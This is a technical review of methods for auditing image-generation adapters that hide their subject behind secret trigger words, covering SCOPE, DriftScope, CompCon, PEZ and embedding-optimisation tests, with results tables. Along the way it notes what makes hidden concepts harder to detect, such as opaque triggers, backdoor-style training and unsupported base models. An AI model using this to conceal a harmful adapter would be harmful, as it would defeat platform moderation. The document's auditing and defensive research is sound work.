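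A control experiment by Qiu and colleagues raises the same concern. They replaced the adapter's leading singular directions with random ones, which should have removed the search's main clue, yet the average discrepancy for invented people was still only 0.258. The search still had some information, because the method's later step of generating pictures and comparing them remained in place. These adapters may put the learned face into almost any portrait, in which case the prompts did reveal it. Alternatively, any photorealistic portrait of roughly the right kind of person may score about 0.26. Looking at the faces could settle this, but Qiu and colleagues report no face-recognition test and list human evaluation as future work.

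The references make the problem worse because they are pictures that the adapted model generated from prompts with the known trigger, not photographs of the person. This choice is reasonable if the question is what the adapter produces, but it means a carrier prompt can score well by matching the adapter's mistakes. If "Window Light" had learned the woman's face poorly, the references would share the wrong nose, and a prompt that reproduced it would score higher for it. The soft window light would also appear in both sets of pictures and bring their vectors closer, whether or not the faces matched.

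Qiu and colleagues also use the same CLIP model to choose the final prompt and to score it. Any blind spot in CLIP therefore affects both steps, although the method is not outright circular, because the choice does not involve the references. Williams (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, found a related problem with programs that search for prompts by CLIP similarity. The programs raised the similarity between the prompt and the target picture, but prompts from an ordinary captioning program often led to pictures closer to those from the original prompt. That result concerns similarity between text and pictures, not between pictures, so it is only a general reason to want a second measure. Wu and colleagues, who had to show that they had recovered actual training pictures, used a measure designed to detect copies.

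Qiu and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the 0.3 threshold separates concepts. They tested each discovered prompt against the adapter's true concept and one other concept, and the threshold was correct 98% of the time. But with only one alternative per adapter, this is only weak evidence that it can separate lookalikes. A harder test would use photographs of several people of the same age, sex and colouring as alternatives. It would also score the base model's pictures from the same prompt, to show how much of the resemblance came from the adapter.

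A moderator who receives "Window Light" cannot compute the discrepancy, because making the references requires the trigger. He has only a carrier prompt and a set of pictures. If the same unfamiliar woman appears in all of them and not in the base model's pictures, he has good reason to think the adapter depicts one particular person. To learn who she is, or whether she exists, he would need a photograph for comparison or someone who recognises her.

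## Can comparing the adapted model with its base model reveal the trigger?

An auditor who has an adapter and its base model can run the same prompt through both, starting from the same noise, and compare the two pictures. Only the adapter differs between the runs, so it must cause any difference between the pictures. On most prompts the difference will be small. The prompt that produces the largest difference may well bring out the hidden concept, and software can search for that prompt even if the auditor doesn't suspect a particular concept or trigger. Several research groups have built tools that search for differences in roughly this way, though mostly for other purposes.

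### DriftScope: which words have changed most

In *DriftScope*, Laria, Han and colleagues (2026) studied what else fine-tuning changes in a model. They ran 10,000 prompts through base models and their adapted versions with matched noise. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks images into separate visual features, to measure each feature's average strength. The averages hardly changed when they ran one model twice with different noise, but fine-tuning usually shifted some features a great deal, even though the prompts were not chosen to suit the training subject.

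Another test measured whether the models could still depict things accurately. Each model generated 240 pictures of every class in a flower-recognition benchmark, and real photographs were then classified by comparing them with the average CLIP vector for each class. Across ten subjects added to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with *DreamBooth*, accuracy fell by an average of 2.9 points, with a standard deviation of 12.2 points, so some fine-tunes must have changed accuracy far more than others.

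The DriftScope tool searches for individual words that expose such changes. It fills the blank in a template such as "A photo of a ..." with the word that makes the two models differ most. A masked language model, a network trained to fill in missing words, proposes the word. The tool places a soft prompt in front of the template. This is a series of adjustable vectors that need not correspond to any text, and changing them changes which word the language model proposes.

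Picking one word from a list is a discrete step, so the search would normally have no gradient to follow. DriftScope replaces this step with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax. A fixed table then matches the word to the closest entry in the image model's own vocabulary.

Both models receive the completed prompt and start denoising from the same noise. In each cross-attention layer, every token has a map of weights that shows how much influence it has at each position in the picture. If $A_b$ and $A_m$ are the maps of the base and adapted models, the search looks for the prompt $p$ that maximises

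$$D(p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{\ell}\left\lVert A_b^{(\ell)}(p, z_s) - A_m^{(\ell)}(p, z_s)\right\rVert_1$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers, $z_1, \dots, z_S$ are the noise seeds, and the double bars add up the absolute differences. Suppose a token's weights at four positions are (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) in the base model and (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) in the adapted one. Its contribution is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6. The search adjusts the soft prompt to raise the total and leaves the weights of both models alone. To save memory, it runs only the first four denoising steps, which largely settle what the picture will contain.

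Laria and colleagues repeat this from 100 starting points for each of five templates, and report the five words that appear most often among those with high scores. Reversing the objective gives the words that change least.

Attention maps don't directly show an auditor changes to the values, because the weights are computed only from the queries and keys. If an adapter stored a face mainly in its value corrections, the first layer it altered would have the same map as in the base model. The maps would differ only later, once the altered image had changed the queries.

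For a model fine-tuned on five photographs of a dog, the top words on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were "baby", "tune", "owner", "body" and "line". On version 2.1 they were "dog", "woman", "cat", "car" and "photo", and on version 3.5 they were "bible", "dragon", "car", "report" and "devil". Laria and colleagues regard the unexpected words as the useful ones, since someone who had trained a model on a dog wouldn't think to check its images of bibles. But an auditor who didn't know about the dog would have found it in only one of the three lists. Of the 18 lists for customised models, only two include the ordinary word for the subject, one for the dog and one for a book.

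The ranking also seems noisy. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, "girl" is among both the words that changed most and the words that changed least in the same five of the six customised models. The pictures support this suspicion. Laria and colleagues generated 100 pictures per word from each model and measured the CLIP similarity of the matched pairs. On version 3.5, the average was 0.81 for both the high-drift and the low-drift words. On version 1.5, it was slightly lower for high-drift words (0.81) than for low-drift words (0.85). The gap was larger on models that had undergone a light form of concept erasure, at 0.88 against 0.96.

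### Comparing finished pictures

*Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) presents CompCon, a tool that compares the pictures two models generate. CompCon starts with 50 prompts and generates three pictures per prompt from each model. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts pictures, then lists attributes that appear more in the first model's pictures than in the second's, such as "flames".

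CLIP then checks each attribute. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be its similarity to the first and second model's pictures. A prompt counts as diverging if

$$s_1 > t \quad\text{and}\quad s_1 - s_2 > \delta$$

In the benchmark tests $t$ was 0.2 and $\delta$ was 0.05. Similarities of 0.27 and 0.20 would pass, and 0.27 and 0.24 would not.

The second stage identifies the kind of prompt that triggers the attribute. A language model reads 25 prompts that diverged and 25 that did not, and describes what sets the first group apart. It then writes 25 new prompts that fit the description. Both models generate images from them, and CLIP checks the results. If ten of the 25 diverge, the description scores 0.4. The new prompts are added to the old ones, and the process repeats. Dunlap and colleagues found that PixArt put flames into pictures when the prompt mentioned strong emotions, while SDXL-Lightning, a fast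 version of SDXL, did not.

CompCon was tested against known answers on 60 differences simulated with a single model. In one, both supposed models received prompts for peaceful scenes, but one of them also received the words "neon colors". A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The first attribute CompCon proposed averaged 0.60. Its description of the prompts averaged 0.59 after one cycle and 0.64 after five, so most of the success came from the first pass over the images.

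VisDiff, an earlier tool, was the closest competitor on attributes, at 0.47. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) introduced the tool, which compares two fixed sets of pictures and looks for a description that is truer of one than of the other. For two sets of horse pictures, one of them entirely from races, a correct description would be "horse racing events". According to *ImageSet2Text* (2025), a captioning model describes ten pictures from each set, and a proposer suggests ten differences based on the captions. After three rounds, a second module ranks the 30 suggestions.

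VisDiff can only detect differences that the captions mention. When the true attribute in one simulated difference was venetian blinds, VisDiff returned "wooden floor" and CompCon returned "striped window blinds". This limitation matters a good deal for faces, since pictures of two similar-looking women may get the same caption.

### Searching for the wording itself

A program could also adjust the prompt directly to make the two models' pictures differ more, but *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) describes two obstacles to using gradients for this. Passing a gradient back through 50 denoising steps takes about 50 times the time and memory of one training step. The gradient must then pass through the table that converts tokens into vectors, but a table lookup is all-or-nothing, so it has no usable gradient. The paper's method, DPO-Diff, uses a shortcut gradient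 that needs no more time or memory as the number of steps grows. It learns which wordings are promising and samples from them with an evolutionary search, repeatedly varying the best prompts found so far.

PEZ, the program from *Hard Prompts Made Easy* that searches for a prompt by its CLIP similarity to an example picture, avoids the image generator altogether. As Williams sets out the method, the program keeps a soft prompt $\xi$ and updates it by

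$$\xi_{i+1} = \xi_i - \eta\,\nabla L\big(\text{Proj}(\xi_i)\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size and Proj replaces each vector with that of the nearest real token. The program therefore measures the slope at a real prompt but applies the change to the soft one.

PEZ keeps both the soft prompt and its nearest token so that small steps can add up. Suppose one token is at 0 on a line, another is at 1, and the soft prompt is at 0.3. The nearest token is the one at 0, and the slope at that token moves the soft prompt 0.1 to the right at each step. After three steps the soft prompt reaches 0.6, and the nearest token is now the one at 1. If PEZ moved the soft prompt back to the nearest token after every step, it would keep going from 0 to 0.1 and back. Williams ran PEZ for 3,000 steps on each picture.

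PEZ needs an example picture of the hidden concept. A moderator could use it to search for a prompt that produces the face of the woman in "Window Light", but only if they already had a photograph of her.

### How the tools did on adapters

Qiu and colleagues ran all five methods on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with readable triggers. The scores are average target-concept discrepancies, with 0.3 as the threshold for a match.

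| Method | Receives pictures of the concept | Real people | Invented people | Anime characters | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | No | 0.396 | 0.333 | 0.393 | 0.383 |
| DriftScope | No | 0.451 | 0.437 | 0.416 | 0.435 |
| CompCon | No | 0.543 | 0.462 | 0.404 | 0.475 |
| DPO-Diff | No | 0.552 | 0.449 | 0.490 | 0.509 |
| PEZ | Yes | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.183 |

None of the four methods that worked without pictures of the concept reached the threshold on average for any kind of concept. Qiu and colleagues' own method, SCOPE, averaged 0.114. They also tested a stripped-down version that drew candidate prompts at random from SCOPE's word lists and kept only the final step of comparing pictures. It averaged 0.393, better than three of the four methods. Searching for differences therefore gained little, if anything, over picking words at random and choosing well between the results.

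However, the comparison comes from Qiu and colleagues, who developed the competing method, and they had to adapt most of the other tools, which were not designed for this task. They put DriftScope's words into its templates, so its final answer could be "A photo of a baby". They used VisDiff's descriptions as prompts, although VisDiff has no step for testing prompts. They kept DPO-Diff's evolutionary search but changed its goal to making the two models' images as different as possible.

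CompCon's main drawback for this task is that it avoids prompts that relate directly to the attribute. Dunlap and colleagues designed it this way because it is no surprise that a prompt about fire produces flames, but an auditor would want to find a prompt that names the hidden person.

The scores are therefore decent evidence that none of these tools can yet be expected to expose an adapter off the shelf. They are weaker evidence against comparison itself, since a comparison tool built for adapters might do better. PEZ's 0.183 should be considered separately, because PEZ was given pictures of the target and never used the adapter during its search. Its success therefore shows how well a search can do with a good description of the target. This comparison of tools did not include the adapters with opaque triggers.

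### Collateral changes and silent prompts

Even if the search worked perfectly, the largest difference between the models might be a side effect of training, such as the soft light that "Window Light" learned along with the woman's face. A tool that compared ordinary portraits from the two models might report only the light. The adapter's false description promises that light, so the report would make the moderator more confident in the description.

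The size of a change also doesn't show whether it was intended. Laria and colleagues found that after one method erased nudity from a model, the prompt word "seal" produced the outside of a house instead of the animal. A search for the largest difference would rank this side effect highly. The results can still provide leads, especially if the auditor reads the whole list, but he needs other evidence to tell the subject of the training from its side effects.

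The other problem is that the test prompts may never activate the concept. If a fraction $q$ of ordinary prompts visibly bring it out, the chance that a batch of 50 contains none of them is $(1-q)^{50}$, which is about 61% if $q$ is 1 in 100 and 99.5% if $q$ is 1 in 10,000. A vision-language model then has nothing to detect, and there is no successful prompt to vary. The difference was much easier to find in CompCon's own benchmark, because 50 of every 250 prompts showed it.

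DriftScope depends less on luck, since attention maps can differ slightly even where the pictures look the same, and that may be enough to guide the search. But it can only propose words in its language model's vocabulary, so while it might find a common first name used as a trigger, it can't fill a single blank with a string of fragments like "zq4vhn". A creator who added ordinary portraits to the training set, as in a backdoor, would make both problems worse by removing most of the faint traces that the search could follow.

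### What an optimised embedding proves

An auditor could adjust the text vectors directly instead of searching for words. The image model in Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives a prompt as 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, called its embedding, and it also accepts vectors that no text would produce. With a photograph of a woman suspected to be the hidden concept, the auditor could adjust all 59,136 numbers until the adapted model drew her. But it would be hard to tell whether her face was in the adapter or the optimisation had put it into the embedding.

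Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) met this difficulty in *Finding DoRI*, a study of memorised training pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two existing methods try to remove such pictures by pruning the weights that seem responsible, or setting them to zero. The original prompts reproduced 98% of the pictures before pruning, 20% after pruning with one method, and none after pruning with the other.

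Kowalczuk and colleagues then adjusted each original prompt's embedding to reduce the model's denoising error on the memorised picture. After 50 steps, the pruned models reproduced 99% and 72% of the pictures. Pruning seems to have cut only the connection between the prompt and the picture.

But an appendix to *Finding DoRI* reports the same procedure on 100 ordinary photographs that the model had not memorised. With 1,000 steps, the model reproduced every one almost perfectly. The embedding has far more numbers than the 16,384 in one of this model's compressed pictures, which makes the result less surprising. Finding an embedding that produces a picture is therefore, by itself, very weak evidence that the model memorised it.

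Memorised pictures took about ten steps to reproduce, pictures the model had generated from other prompts took about 200, and ordinary photographs took about 500. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore stopped at 50 steps, a limit within which no more than 2% of the unmemorised pictures were reproduced.

They also tried to exclude false positives by limiting the embeddings to realistic lengths. The embeddings of 400,000 real captions all had a length of about 250, and no text seemed able to exceed 280. The search still reproduced unmemorised photographs, though it needed 2,000 steps with a cap of 280 and 10,000 with a cap of 220, so limiting the number of steps remained the only safeguard that worked.

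An auditor could not simply apply the same limit to an adapter, because the limit comes from one base model and from near-exact copies of single pictures, whereas "Window Light" has learned a face that it can put into new scenes. Those scenes may be more like the pictures that took 200 steps. A better control would run the same optimisation on the base model, and test both models on photographs of other women. If the adapted model reached this woman's face in 20 steps while the base model needed 400, and other faces took equally long on both, the adapter would be the likely source.

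Even a convincing embedding would reveal nothing about the trigger's wording. Kowalczuk and colleagues searched 100 times for an embedding that reproduces one memorised picture, starting from a random point each time. Every search succeeded, but the embeddings they found stayed close to their starting points, scattered across the space.

A prompt in real words is better evidence than a vector because it can hold so little information about a picture. Each token is one of 49,408, so it holds at most about 15.6 bits. The encoder accepts up to 75 tokens of text, which gives a maximum of 1,170 bits, or less than 150 bytes. That is too little to describe an unknown woman's face well enough to identify her. If a word prompt reliably produces her face, the detail must come from the adapter's weights or, if she is famous, perhaps from the base model's. But word prompts are harder to find. When Kowalczuk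 and colleagues searched for words instead of vectors, they recovered none of the pictures that pruning had suppressed.

Research on erased concepts offers ways to look for stored content without optimising any text. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven erasure methods on 13 concepts, distinguishing models that have lost a concept from models that only steer away from it. In one test, they gave the erased model a picture of the concept with the middle missing and asked it to fill the gap. In another, the original model ran the first five or ten of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finished the picture. Both tests give the erased model some information about the concept, so a recognisable result is only moderate evidence of what the model still holds.

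In a third, cleaner test, Lu and colleagues used the original prompt and added extra random noise at every denoising step. Several models from which churches had supposedly been erased generated them again, including some on which optimised text inputs had failed. Random noise contains no picture of a church, so the content must have been in the weights. An auditor could try extra noise on an adapter too, but Lu and colleagues used the name of the erased concept as the prompt, and a moderator looking at "Window Light" wouldn't know what concept to name.

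## Can the adapter's own weights point to a revealing prompt?

A moderator who doesn't know which concept to look for can still examine the adapter's weights. During training, the captions' text vectors shaped every correction to the key and value matrices, so the input side of those corrections should hold some trace of the wording. Wu and colleagues use this trace to recover part of the training caption, while Qiu and colleagues use it in SCOPE to find a carrier prompt, which need not resemble the caption.

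### Recovering words from the caption

In the simplest case, every training caption is the same single word, with text vector $e_0$. A projection layer multiplies this vector by its matrix $W$. Whatever the error in the picture, the gradient for $W$ at step $j$ is some column of numbers $g_j$ times $e_0^\top$. If training just subtracts a small multiple $\eta$ of each gradient, the total change is

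$$\Delta W = -\eta\Big(\sum_j g_j\Big)\,e_0^\top$$

Every row of $\Delta W$ is then a multiple of $e_0$. Without using any pictures, an investigator can scale the vector $e_i$ of each candidate word to length 1 and compute $\Delta W e_i$. The length of the result is proportional to the overlap between $e_i$ and $e_0$, so the word from the caption gives the longest output.

Real captions have several words, and the encoder turns each caption into 77 vectors, so the rows of $\Delta W$ are mixtures. The usual optimizers also rescale each gradient entry separately, which adds errors. Wu and colleagues reduce these errors by pooling about 20 projection layers that receive the same text vectors and looking for the main direction that their rows share. Computing this direction from the change in the weights failed in most cases. They got better results by computing the main direction of the fine-tuned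 weights and subtracting that of the base weights. They attribute the improvement to the result staying close to the vectors of real prompts. This explanation is plausible but doesn't follow from the derivation above, so the support for the method is empirical.

To turn a direction into words, they use PEZ's technique of keeping a soft prompt and computing the gradient at the nearest real tokens. They optimize for the strongest response from the weights, whereas PEZ optimizes for similarity to a picture. A search of 1,000 steps took up to two minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

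Wu and colleagues tried this on four models, each fine-tuned on one painter's work with captions such as "art style of Fauvism henri matisse". When they limited the answer to three words, the search returned "henri paintings matisse" for that model and "suggestions impressionism monet" for another. All four answers contained part of the painter's name, and they still did after a language model had expanded each caption into a full sentence. With captions of two or three sentences, the search found van Gogh's name, but only the word "impressionism" for Monet and nothing relevant for Matisse or Leonardo.

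Even a partial caption helped. Using the three-word answers as captions, Wu and colleagues recovered 15% of the training pictures by the looser of their two standards, compared with 35% using the true captions and none using an empty caption.

"Window Light" would be a different kind of test. Its captions are 20 to 45 words long, about the length at which the search began to fail. But each of Wu and colleagues' models had one fixed caption, while the captions for "Window Light" share only "zq4vhn woman". The varying words might partly cancel out and make the shared ones easier to find.

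A low-rank adapter also preserves less of the caption than the models in this test, where training changed the full matrices. In a full matrix, the input side of the first update points exactly along the cue $a$ from the caption. In an adapter, as Africa and colleagues worked out, it points along $A_0^\top A_0\,a$, where $A_0$ is random. If the entries of $A_0$ are independent, the cosine between this direction and the true cue is about

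$$\sqrt{\frac{r}{r+d}}$$

for rank $r$ and $d$ inputs. With 768 inputs, that is 0.38 at rank 128 and 0.14 at rank 16, while two unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.04. The trace therefore survives the first step but is much fainter at low rank. Later steps adjust $A$ and may sharpen it, so these figures are only a rough guide. They do suggest some caution about SCOPE's results, because Qiu and colleagues trained their own adapters at rank 128, and only 1.7% of the adapters in the UK AI Security Institute's survey had that rank.

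The caption method also assumes that training did not change the text encoder. If it did, the text vectors changed too, and the first trained layer is inside the encoder. This assumption fails for 49.5% of the detailed training recipes that Africa and colleagues surveyed, because those recipes included the text encoder.

### What SCOPE looks for

Qiu and colleagues start from what a good carrier prompt should do. The adapted model's pictures from it should resemble one another, which they call coherence. The pictures should differ from the base model's, which they call distinctiveness. And the prompt's text vectors should overlap strongly with the leading input directions of the adapter, which they call alignment. The ideal prompt $p^\star$ maximises a weighted sum of the three:

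$$p^\star = \arg\max_p\ \big[\alpha\,\text{Coh}(p) + \beta\,\text{Dist}(p) + \gamma\,\text{Align}(p)\big]$$

Coherence alone is not enough, because the prompt "the Eiffel Tower at noon" gives similar pictures on any model. Requiring distinctiveness as well excludes that prompt but would still admit one that brings out only a side effect of training. Alignment is meant to exclude side effects, assuming that the main subject changes the weights the most.

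SCOPE searches by alignment alone until a few dozen prompts remain, then generates pictures from those and uses coherence and distinctiveness to choose among them. It never computes the weighted sum, because measuring those two terms for every candidate would mean generating far too many pictures.

Qiu and colleagues define their target as the concept the creator intended to train, but no term in their formula measures intention. For "Window Light", a prompt that brought out only the soft light might score well on all three terms. In practice the light and the face would probably appear together, and the moderator would have to notice that the woman was the same in every image.

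### Scoring a prompt without generating a picture

SCOPE computes alignment only for layers whose input comes from the text alone, namely those in the text encoder and the key and value projections in cross-attention. It therefore doesn't need to run the denoising network at this stage.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL both use a U-Net as their denoising network. The first half, the down path, shrinks the compressed picture in stages, and the second half, the up path, enlarges it again. SCOPE treats the text encoder, the down path and the up path as separate groups of layers and skips the few layers between the two paths.

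In each layer, SCOPE takes the two leading right singular vectors, $v_1$ and $v_2$. It scales the text vector at each token to length 1, written $\hat h$, and computes

$$g = (v_1^\top \hat h)^2\,(v_2^\top \hat h)^2$$

The toy layer from earlier had $v_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $v_2 = (0.8,\ -0.6)$, with singular values of 5 and 0.5. A token with the vector $(1,\ 0)$ overlaps with them by 0.6 and 0.8, so

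$$g = 0.6^2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.36 \times 0.64 \approx 0.23$$

This is close to the maximum of 0.25, which a token scores when it overlaps equally with both. A token exactly along $v_1$ scores $1 \times 0 = 0$, although it produces the layer's longest possible output, with a length of 5 compared with about 3 for $(1,\ 0)$.

The score therefore does not measure how strongly the adapter responds. Qiu and colleagues multiply the overlaps so that a token cannot get a high score from one direction alone. The number of directions did not matter much. On their main set of adapters, the average target-concept discrepancy was 0.128 with one direction, 0.114 with two and 0.127 with four.

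Squaring the overlaps also discards their signs. A token at $(-1,\ 0)$ scores 0.23, the same as one at $(1,\ 0)$, but it produces the opposite correction, which would push the picture away from whatever $(1,\ 0)$ adds. The search score doesn't distinguish the two tokens, which is one reason to generate pictures before accepting a prompt.

A candidate word or phrase may contain several tokens, so SCOPE takes the best token in each layer and averages over the layers in the group. Suppose a two-token word scores 0.20 and 0.05 in one layer, and 0.02 and 0.10 in another. If those are the only layers in the group, the word's score is

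$$\frac{0.20 + 0.10}{2} = 0.15$$

The prompt's score is the average over all its words and phrases. Scores in a real layer are much smaller, because a random direction in 768 dimensions would have a $g$ of only about two millionths. This doesn't affect the search, which uses only the ranking of the scores.

### Building words from fragments

A search over whole words in CLIP's vocabulary would miss the many names that the tokenizer splits into pieces, so SCOPE also assembles words from pieces.

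For each group of layers, the search keeps the 30 best-scoring fragments that can begin a word and joins each to every fragment that can end one. It scores each result as a complete word, because two fragments that score poorly alone may score well together. It then tries inserting a third fragment into the middle of the best pairs, chosen from high-scoring fragments and all fragments of one or two letters. This presumably explains why the prompt for the Brad Pitt adapter contains "braddepitt", which looks like "brad" and "pitt" with "de" between them.

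SCOPE discards any assembled word that the tokenizer would not reproduce when the word is typed. It also drops near-duplicates of better words and words that score lower than their own best fragment. The fragments contain only letters, so this step could never produce "zq4vhn".

The other ingredients are ordinary vocabulary words and two-word phrases. Qiu and colleagues took the phrases from a public collection of Stable Diffusion prompts, keeping the 3,000 most frequent pairs of adjacent words that met their length limits. They use the same phrases for every adapter. Each group of layers ends up with a pool of 30 words and 20 phrases, and assembled words compete with ordinary ones for the 30 word places. A candidate that scores well in more than one group goes to the one where it ranks highest.

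A full prompt has three candidates from each pool, or nine in total. Counting different orders separately, three pools of 50 allow

$$(50 \times 49 \times 48)^3 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{15}$$

prompts. SCOPE cannot just take the best three from each pool, because the text encoder gives a word different vectors in different company. It has to encode each full prompt and score it afresh.

### Searching by evolution

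SCOPE starts with 48 prompts drawn from the pools, with higher-ranked candidates more likely to be included. To choose a parent, it picks three prompts at random and keeps the best-aligned one. It mixes the words of two parents, replaces some words with others from the same pool, and scores the offspring. It repeats this for 100 generations and runs the whole search three times.

Such a search tends to fill up with copies of one good prompt. To prevent this, SCOPE treats prompts that differ in at most three words or phrases as one family and lets only the best member of each family compete. It also occasionally adds new random prompts. Every third generation, it takes up to four of the leading prompts and tries every possible replacement for each of their words.

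Three runs of 48 prompts over 100 generations come to 14,400 evaluations. If SCOPE judged each prompt by its pictures, with five noise seeds on both the adapted and the base model, it would have to generate

$$14{,}400 \times 5 \times 2 = 144{,}000$$

pictures. Wu and colleagues measured 3.6 seconds per picture for an adapted Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an A100, which would make this 144 hours of work for one adapter. The count leaves out the word-by-word replacements, which could add as many as 335,000 further evaluations.

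The search instead ends with a shortlist of at most about 48 prompts, including the best from each run, some deliberately different ones, and shortened versions of a few. They need about 480 pictures, which take 29 minutes at the same speed.

Qiu and colleagues report no running times, so it is unclear how long SCOPE takes to score the prompts. Generating the pictures alone would take a lot of computing if SCOPE were used routinely. At half an hour per adapter, the 868,069 adapters that CivitAI users trained in one month would occupy roughly 570 A100s day and night. A platform could more easily run SCOPE only on uploads that already look suspicious for some other reason.

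### Choosing between the finalists

For each shortlisted prompt, SCOPE generates five pictures with the base model and five with the adapted model, using matched noise, and converts them into CLIP vectors. It first drops any prompt whose pictures are less alike under the adapted model than under the base model. This comparison means faces and painting styles don't have to meet the same fixed similarity threshold.

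The remaining prompts receive a score with two parts. One part, called consensus, measures how closely a prompt's pictures resemble those from the other surviving prompts. The other is distinctiveness, the average distance from the base model's pictures, and it counts half as much. If one prompt has a consensus of 0.80 and a distinctiveness of 0.40, its score is

$$0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 1.00$$

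A prompt whose pictures differ from those of every other prompt might have a consensus of 0.55 and a distinctiveness of 0.65, for a score of 0.875. It would have won if only distinctiveness counted. Consensus works like a vote among the prompts, on the reasoning that they all align with the same directions in the weights and so should mostly bring out the same thing.

### How well the prompts work

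The table gives the average target-concept discrepancy for adapters with readable triggers. A score of 0.3 or less counts as a match.

| Kind of concept | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.078 | 0.111 |
| Invented people | 0.178 | 0.212 |
| Anime characters | 0.123 | 0.173 |
| Painting styles | 0.264 | 0.249 |

For the people and anime characters on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average was 0.114. In all three categories, SCOPE did better than PEZ, which had pictures of the concept, though only slightly for invented people.

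The styles came closest to failing, probably in part because varied pictures raise the lowest score a prompt can reach. The published examples look better than one would expect from the scores. Prompts for an oil-painting adapter produced the same brushwork and colours across different subjects, and prompts for a stained-glass adapter produced the dark lead lines and bright panes.

Qiu and colleagues report only averages for each kind of concept. An average of 0.178 could mean that nearly every search succeeded moderately well or that most succeeded very well and a few failed, a difference that would matter to a moderator.

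### Which parts do the work

Qiu and colleagues also ran SCOPE on the Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters with one part removed or changed at a time.

| Version of SCOPE | Mean discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.114 |
| No assembled words | 0.122 |
| No comparison of pictures | 0.130 |
| Random combinations from the pools | 0.135 |
| Pictures compared without consensus | 0.208 |
| Random directions in place of the leading ones | 0.334 |
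| No weight-guided search at all | 0.393 |
| Weakest directions in place of the leading ones | 0.398 |

The weights clearly matter most. With random directions, SCOPE missed the threshold on average, even though it used the same number of directions and the same final comparison of pictures. Using the weakest directions worked about as badly as skipping the weight-guided search. This is good evidence that the leading directions hold information about the concept, or at least about its readable trigger.

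Most of that information seems to be in the pools. Combining their contents at random gave 0.135, so the evolutionary search adds only a modest improvement. Choosing the words that scored best individually did worse than random choice, at 0.173, presumably because words that do well alone can worsen one another's scores in a prompt.

Comparing pictures lowers the average only from 0.130 to 0.114. Without consensus, the average is 0.208, which is worse than not comparing pictures at all. That fits the poor results of tools that look for the largest difference between two models. Removing distinctiveness but keeping consensus raises the average only slightly, from 0.114 to 0.119.

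The layers differ in importance too. The average rose to 0.183 without the up path and to 0.151 without the down path. Without the text encoder, it was 0.131. This last figure is reassuring because many creators do not train the text encoder, so their adapters have nothing to score there. Invented people depended most on the down path, and their average rose from 0.178 to 0.271 without it.

### How much of the success is finding a name

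For the Brad Pitt adapter, whose trigger was "brad pitt", SCOPE found a prompt that contains "bradldpitt", "braddepitt", "deborpitt" and "bradhttp", along with words such as "picture" and "dark". For an adapter of the video-game character Chun-Li, whose trigger was "ChunLi", the prompt contains "chunligirl", "chunchunli" and "chunli". For an adapter of an invented woman called Elise Rowan, the prompt contains her first name and surname as separate words.

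In these cases, the search has mostly recovered words from the captions, as Wu and colleagues' method does. This is still useful, because a moderator who repeatedly saw "brad" and "pitt" in the word pools would know whom to suspect before generating any pictures. Qiu and colleagues present these prompts as representative examples, but they don't report how many of the benchmark's prompts contain pieces of the trigger.

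Finding a famous name is weaker evidence about the adapter, because some of the resemblance may come from the base model. The very low average for real people, 0.078, does not show how much the adapter contributed.

The invented people avoid this problem, and the weights helped much less with them. Replacing random directions with the leading ones lowered the average discrepancy from 0.396 to 0.078 for real people, but only from 0.258 to 0.178 for invented ones. Even the invented people in this comparison had readable names as triggers. The average discrepancy for people roughly doubled when the triggers were opaque.

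SCOPE can succeed without the exact trigger, as it did for the watercolour adapter. For "Window Light", it would probably have to rely on the other constant word in the captions, "woman", and on any other words near the leading directions. Several of these words together might produce the face, or they might produce a generic portrait with soft light, which would match the listing's description.

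### Which adapters the method covers

SCOPE returns only one concept. If an adapter were trained equally on two people, the consensus step would tend to favour whichever person appeared from more of the shortlisted prompts, and the search might never reveal the other. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that such adapters may need repeated searches. The word lists contain only short English words and phrases in ASCII characters, so the tests did not cover adapters trained on Japanese captions, for example. The tests also did not cover adapters that had been merged with others or stored at reduced precision. Qiu and colleagues caution that if SCOPE finds nothing, that is not evidence that the adapter is harmless.

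SCOPE also needs corrections in layers that take their input from text, and some adapters that change only feed-forward or projection layers may have no such corrections.

The choice of base model excludes many more adapters. Qiu and colleagues tested only U-Nets, and 68.7% of the adapters that Africa and colleagues surveyed were for FLUX, which is not a U-Net. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made nude pictures on the message board 4chan, found a different mix there, with 35.9% of shared adapters for SDXL and 29.5% for FLUX. SCOPE may therefore cover a larger share of adapters in some communities that worry moderators most, though still not all of them.

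Extending SCOPE to FLUX would take more than changing a list of layers. A U-Net passes the same finished text vectors to every cross-attention layer, whereas FLUX updates its text vectors together with the picture. After the first block, they depend on the half-finished picture, so an auditor can't compute them in advance. The auditor would have to either score only the earliest text layers, which doesn't require running the model, or run at least part of the denoising for every candidate prompt. Nobody has shown whether the earliest layers hold enough of the signal.

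No one outside the original team seems to have repeated SCOPE's results on the models it covers. The paper dates from October 2026, so there has been little time to try. An independent test on ordinary low-rank adapters would be especially informative.

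## Can a harmful adapter be recognised without prompts or images?

SCOPE generates about 480 pictures for each adapter it examines, and a person then has to look at some of them. This method cannot be used when the suspected concept is child sexual abuse material. Suriyakumar and colleagues explain that trying to generate such material is unlawful in the United States and several other jurisdictions, whatever the purpose and even if the attempt fails. A platform that had found a likely carrier prompt could not lawfully try it, even to confirm that it should delete an upload.

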